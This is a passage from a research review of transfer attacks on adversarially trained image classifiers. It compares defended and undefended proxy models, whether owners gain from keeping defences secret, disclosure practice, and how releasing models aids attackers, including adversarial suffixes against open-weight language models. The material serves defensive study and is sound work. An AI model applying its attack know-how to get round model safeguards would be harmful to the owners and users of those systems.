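An attack built on a defended proxy works better against either target. It cuts the undefended target's accuracy to 26.58%, compared with 32.88% when the proxy is undefended, and the defended target's accuracy to 13.16%, compared with 48.09%. An attacker who doesn't know whether the target is defended will therefore choose a defended proxy. The owner can predict this and will choose the undefended target, which keeps 26.58% accuracy instead of 13.16%.

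Keeping the choice of defence secret gains the owner nothing. If the owner announces an undefended target, the attacker uses a defended proxy and the target keeps 26.58% accuracy, compared with 13.16% if the owner announces a defended one. The owner therefore does better with an undefended target, and the solution is the same whether both sides choose at once (a Nash game) or the owner announces first (a Stackelberg game).

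Defended proxies were fairly consistently better than undefended ones for attacking undefended targets. For all four proxy architectures, attacks built on the defended version lowered the targets' accuracy by 3 to 12 points more on average. The undefended version did better in only five of the 32 pairings, three of which paired a small model with a larger one of the same design. For example, attacks built on the small undefended DenseNet left the larger one with 8.45% accuracy, compared with 11.95% for attacks built on the defended DenseNet. An attacker who knows an undefended target's architecture may therefore still prefer an undefended proxy of the same design.

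Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes models rely on features that other models share. In a picture of an ostrich, an adversarially trained network relied most on the bird's head, body and legs, while an ordinary network relied more on feather texture and background. An attack that disrupts an object's whole shape might well fool more models than one that disrupts texture. But the only evidence for this explanation is a few example pictures.

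### Why the results differ

The most obvious difference is the perturbation budget. Awad and colleagues used 16/255, while the other two teams used 4/255 on ImageNet. As the perturbation grows, gradient similarity matters less and the proxy's smoothness matters more.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, found that adversarial training makes a proxy smoother, which helps attacks transfer, but tends to make its gradients less like those of ordinary models, which hinders transfer. Mild adversarial training therefore produced better proxies than ordinary training, but the benefit shrank or reversed as the training became stronger. With a ResNet-50 target on CIFAR-10, raising the perturbation budget from 4/255 to 16/255 increased the correlation between a proxy's smoothness and attack success from 0.54 to 0.75, while the correlation between gradient similarity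 and attack success fell from 0.91 to 0.76.

Their tests on three commercial image services show both effects. They trained their own proxies on ten ImageNet classes. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Proxy's training | Amazon, 8/255 | Amazon, 16/255 | Baidu, 8/255 | Baidu, 16/255 | Aliyun, 8/255 | Aliyun, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.4% | 13.4% | 30.0% | 53.8% | 18.6% | 52.2% |
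| Mild adversarial | 9.6% | 24.0% | 38.2% | 60.4% | 35.0% | 82.6% |
| Strong adversarial | 7.8% | 16.0% | 22.2% | 53.4% | 15.6% | 60.0% |

At a budget of 8/255, the strongly defended proxy did worse than the ordinary one on all three services. At 16/255, it did better on two and about equally well on the third. So the better choice of proxy can depend on the budget, even against the same target.

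The studies also used defences of different strengths. Awad and colleagues trained their models with a budget of 2/255, half the level at which RobustBench tests ImageNet models. Their proxies were probably closer to the mildly robust end, where adversarial training helps the attacker most. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) likewise reports that slightly robust proxies are much better than ordinary ones for attacks that aim at a specific wrong label.

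The same mild training left the defended targets weak. The attack changed colour values by up to eight times as much as the targets were trained to withstand. Even with changes limited to 4/255, a white-box attack reduced the eight defended targets to between 11% and 19% accuracy. Against a stronger white-box attack at the same limit, the nine leaderboard models that Djilani and colleagues tested kept 25% to 60% accuracy.

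Awad and colleagues' game favours an undefended target because undefended models had higher clean accuracy. Before any attack, their undefended targets averaged 78.3% and their defended ones 64.3%, a gap of 14 points. Attacks from defended proxies lowered accuracy by almost the same amount on both, 51.7 points on the undefended targets and 51.2 on the defended ones, so the defended targets did worse because they had started lower. The result is therefore a poor argument for leaving a model undefended, particularly if its owner can defend it without losing so much clean accuracy. For the models in Fenaux and colleagues' study, the gap on ImageNet was only about four points. The conclusion about secrecy would be the same whether we measured accuracy after the attack or the drop in accuracy, because the attacker prefers the defended proxy in both cases.

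The choice of attack may matter too. Awad and colleagues used only the MIG attack in their main test. At each step, MIG averages the proxy's gradients over 20 versions of the picture, from nearly black to full brightness. Neither of the other studies included it. Fenaux and colleagues included LGV, which retrains the proxy before attacking, and a mismatched proxy often made it only slightly less successful. Undefended CIFAR-10 targets misclassified 98.4% of the pictures LGV made using an undefended proxy and 95.5% of those it made using the most robust defended one. Fenaux and colleagues suspect that the retraining weakens the proxy's defence.

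No one has run both sets of models at both perturbation budgets, so it isn't clear how much each difference contributes. The best guess is that matching helps when the perturbation must be small and the defended proxies are strongly trained, and that mildly defended proxies work best when the attacker can use larger perturbations, as many real attackers can.

### What to hide and what to publish

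In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designs leak and are slow to replace, whereas a key is easy to change. A classifier's closest equivalent to a key is its parameters and any random choices it makes while running. On this principle, an owner can publish the training method but should keep the parameters secret.

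A model's parameters make a weaker key than a cipher's, because a picture that fools one model often fools another trained by the same method, whereas breaking a message under one key of a good cipher doesn't help with a message under another. The DVERGE ensemble lost 33 points of accuracy when the attacker's proxies had the same training. That is far more than secrecy helped in the games of Fenaux and colleagues, so hiding *which* defence a model uses could help much more than hiding whether it has one. Fenaux and colleagues likewise expect larger gains from mixing several dissimilar defences in secret, but they didn't test this.

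Keeping the method secret is still fragile protection. The number of published defences is limited, so an attacker can prepare an attack image for each likely one. If the method leaks, the owner has to retrain the model with a different defence, and may not learn of the leak until the attacks begin.

Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. Outside researchers broke random resizing and padding, the ADP ensemble and twelve other published defences that had looked sound in their developers' own tests. If these defences had been secret, their owners might still be relying on them. The attacks were white-box, but ADP also failed against transfer attacks.

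An owner who discloses a defence risks losing a fraction of a percentage point if the attacker learns only that the defence exists, and perhaps much more if the attacker can copy it. In return, the owner may learn that the measured accuracy is wrong by tens of points. Disclosure can also be partial. The owner could give outside testers the full method and a copy of the model under a confidentiality agreement, and tell the public only what kind of defence it is and how it performed. The parameters, detection thresholds and random seeds can stay private. Fenaux and colleagues say that Anthropic and OpenAI already champion openness about their defences.

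### How releasing a model affects other owners

Anyone who publishes a defended classifier also gives attackers a defended proxy to use against other people's models. In tests by Awad and colleagues, using a defended proxy lowered the accuracy of defended targets from 48.09% to 13.16%. They call this an "ecosystem risk" and propose that researchers test both how well a robust model resists attacks and how well attacks made on it transfer to other models. A developer could test transfer before a release by attacking the new model and running the resulting pictures through a range of existing models.

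The harm from releasing a defended model depends on what is already public. Fenaux and colleagues collected 92 defended classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and found that a more robust proxy was not clearly better than a less robust one. Releasing another model for either dataset would probably change little. But releasing the first robust model for a task, such as reading a particular kind of medical scan, could help attackers considerably.

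Open-weight language models raise a similar concern, according to the NIST taxonomy. The risk may be greatest when a developer publishes one model and keeps a closely related one private, since some attacks transfer well only between near-copies. But suffixes computed on models closely related to Mistral worked hardly better against it than suffixes computed on unrelated models, so the danger varies with the attack. The studies of defended proxies covered only image classifiers, so their results may not hold for safety training in chatbots.

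Defenders use public models too. PubDef trains on attacks made from robust public models and does much worse without them. The best safety filter that McKenzie and colleagues tested was Gemma 2, an open-weight model. Researchers also rely on open models to study why attacks transfer, because they can't inspect the internal activations of closed ones.

The risks of releasing a model come before these benefits. An attacker can use the model on the day of its release, while a defender needs time to make adversarial examples with it and retrain. Owners who never retrain bear the risk without this benefit. A developer could shorten the delay for defenders by giving owners of similar systems early access to the model.

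Withholding a defended model protects other owners mainly from attackers who can't train one themselves. When the method is public and training takes little compute, as with AnchorRep, a determined attacker can make their own defended proxy.
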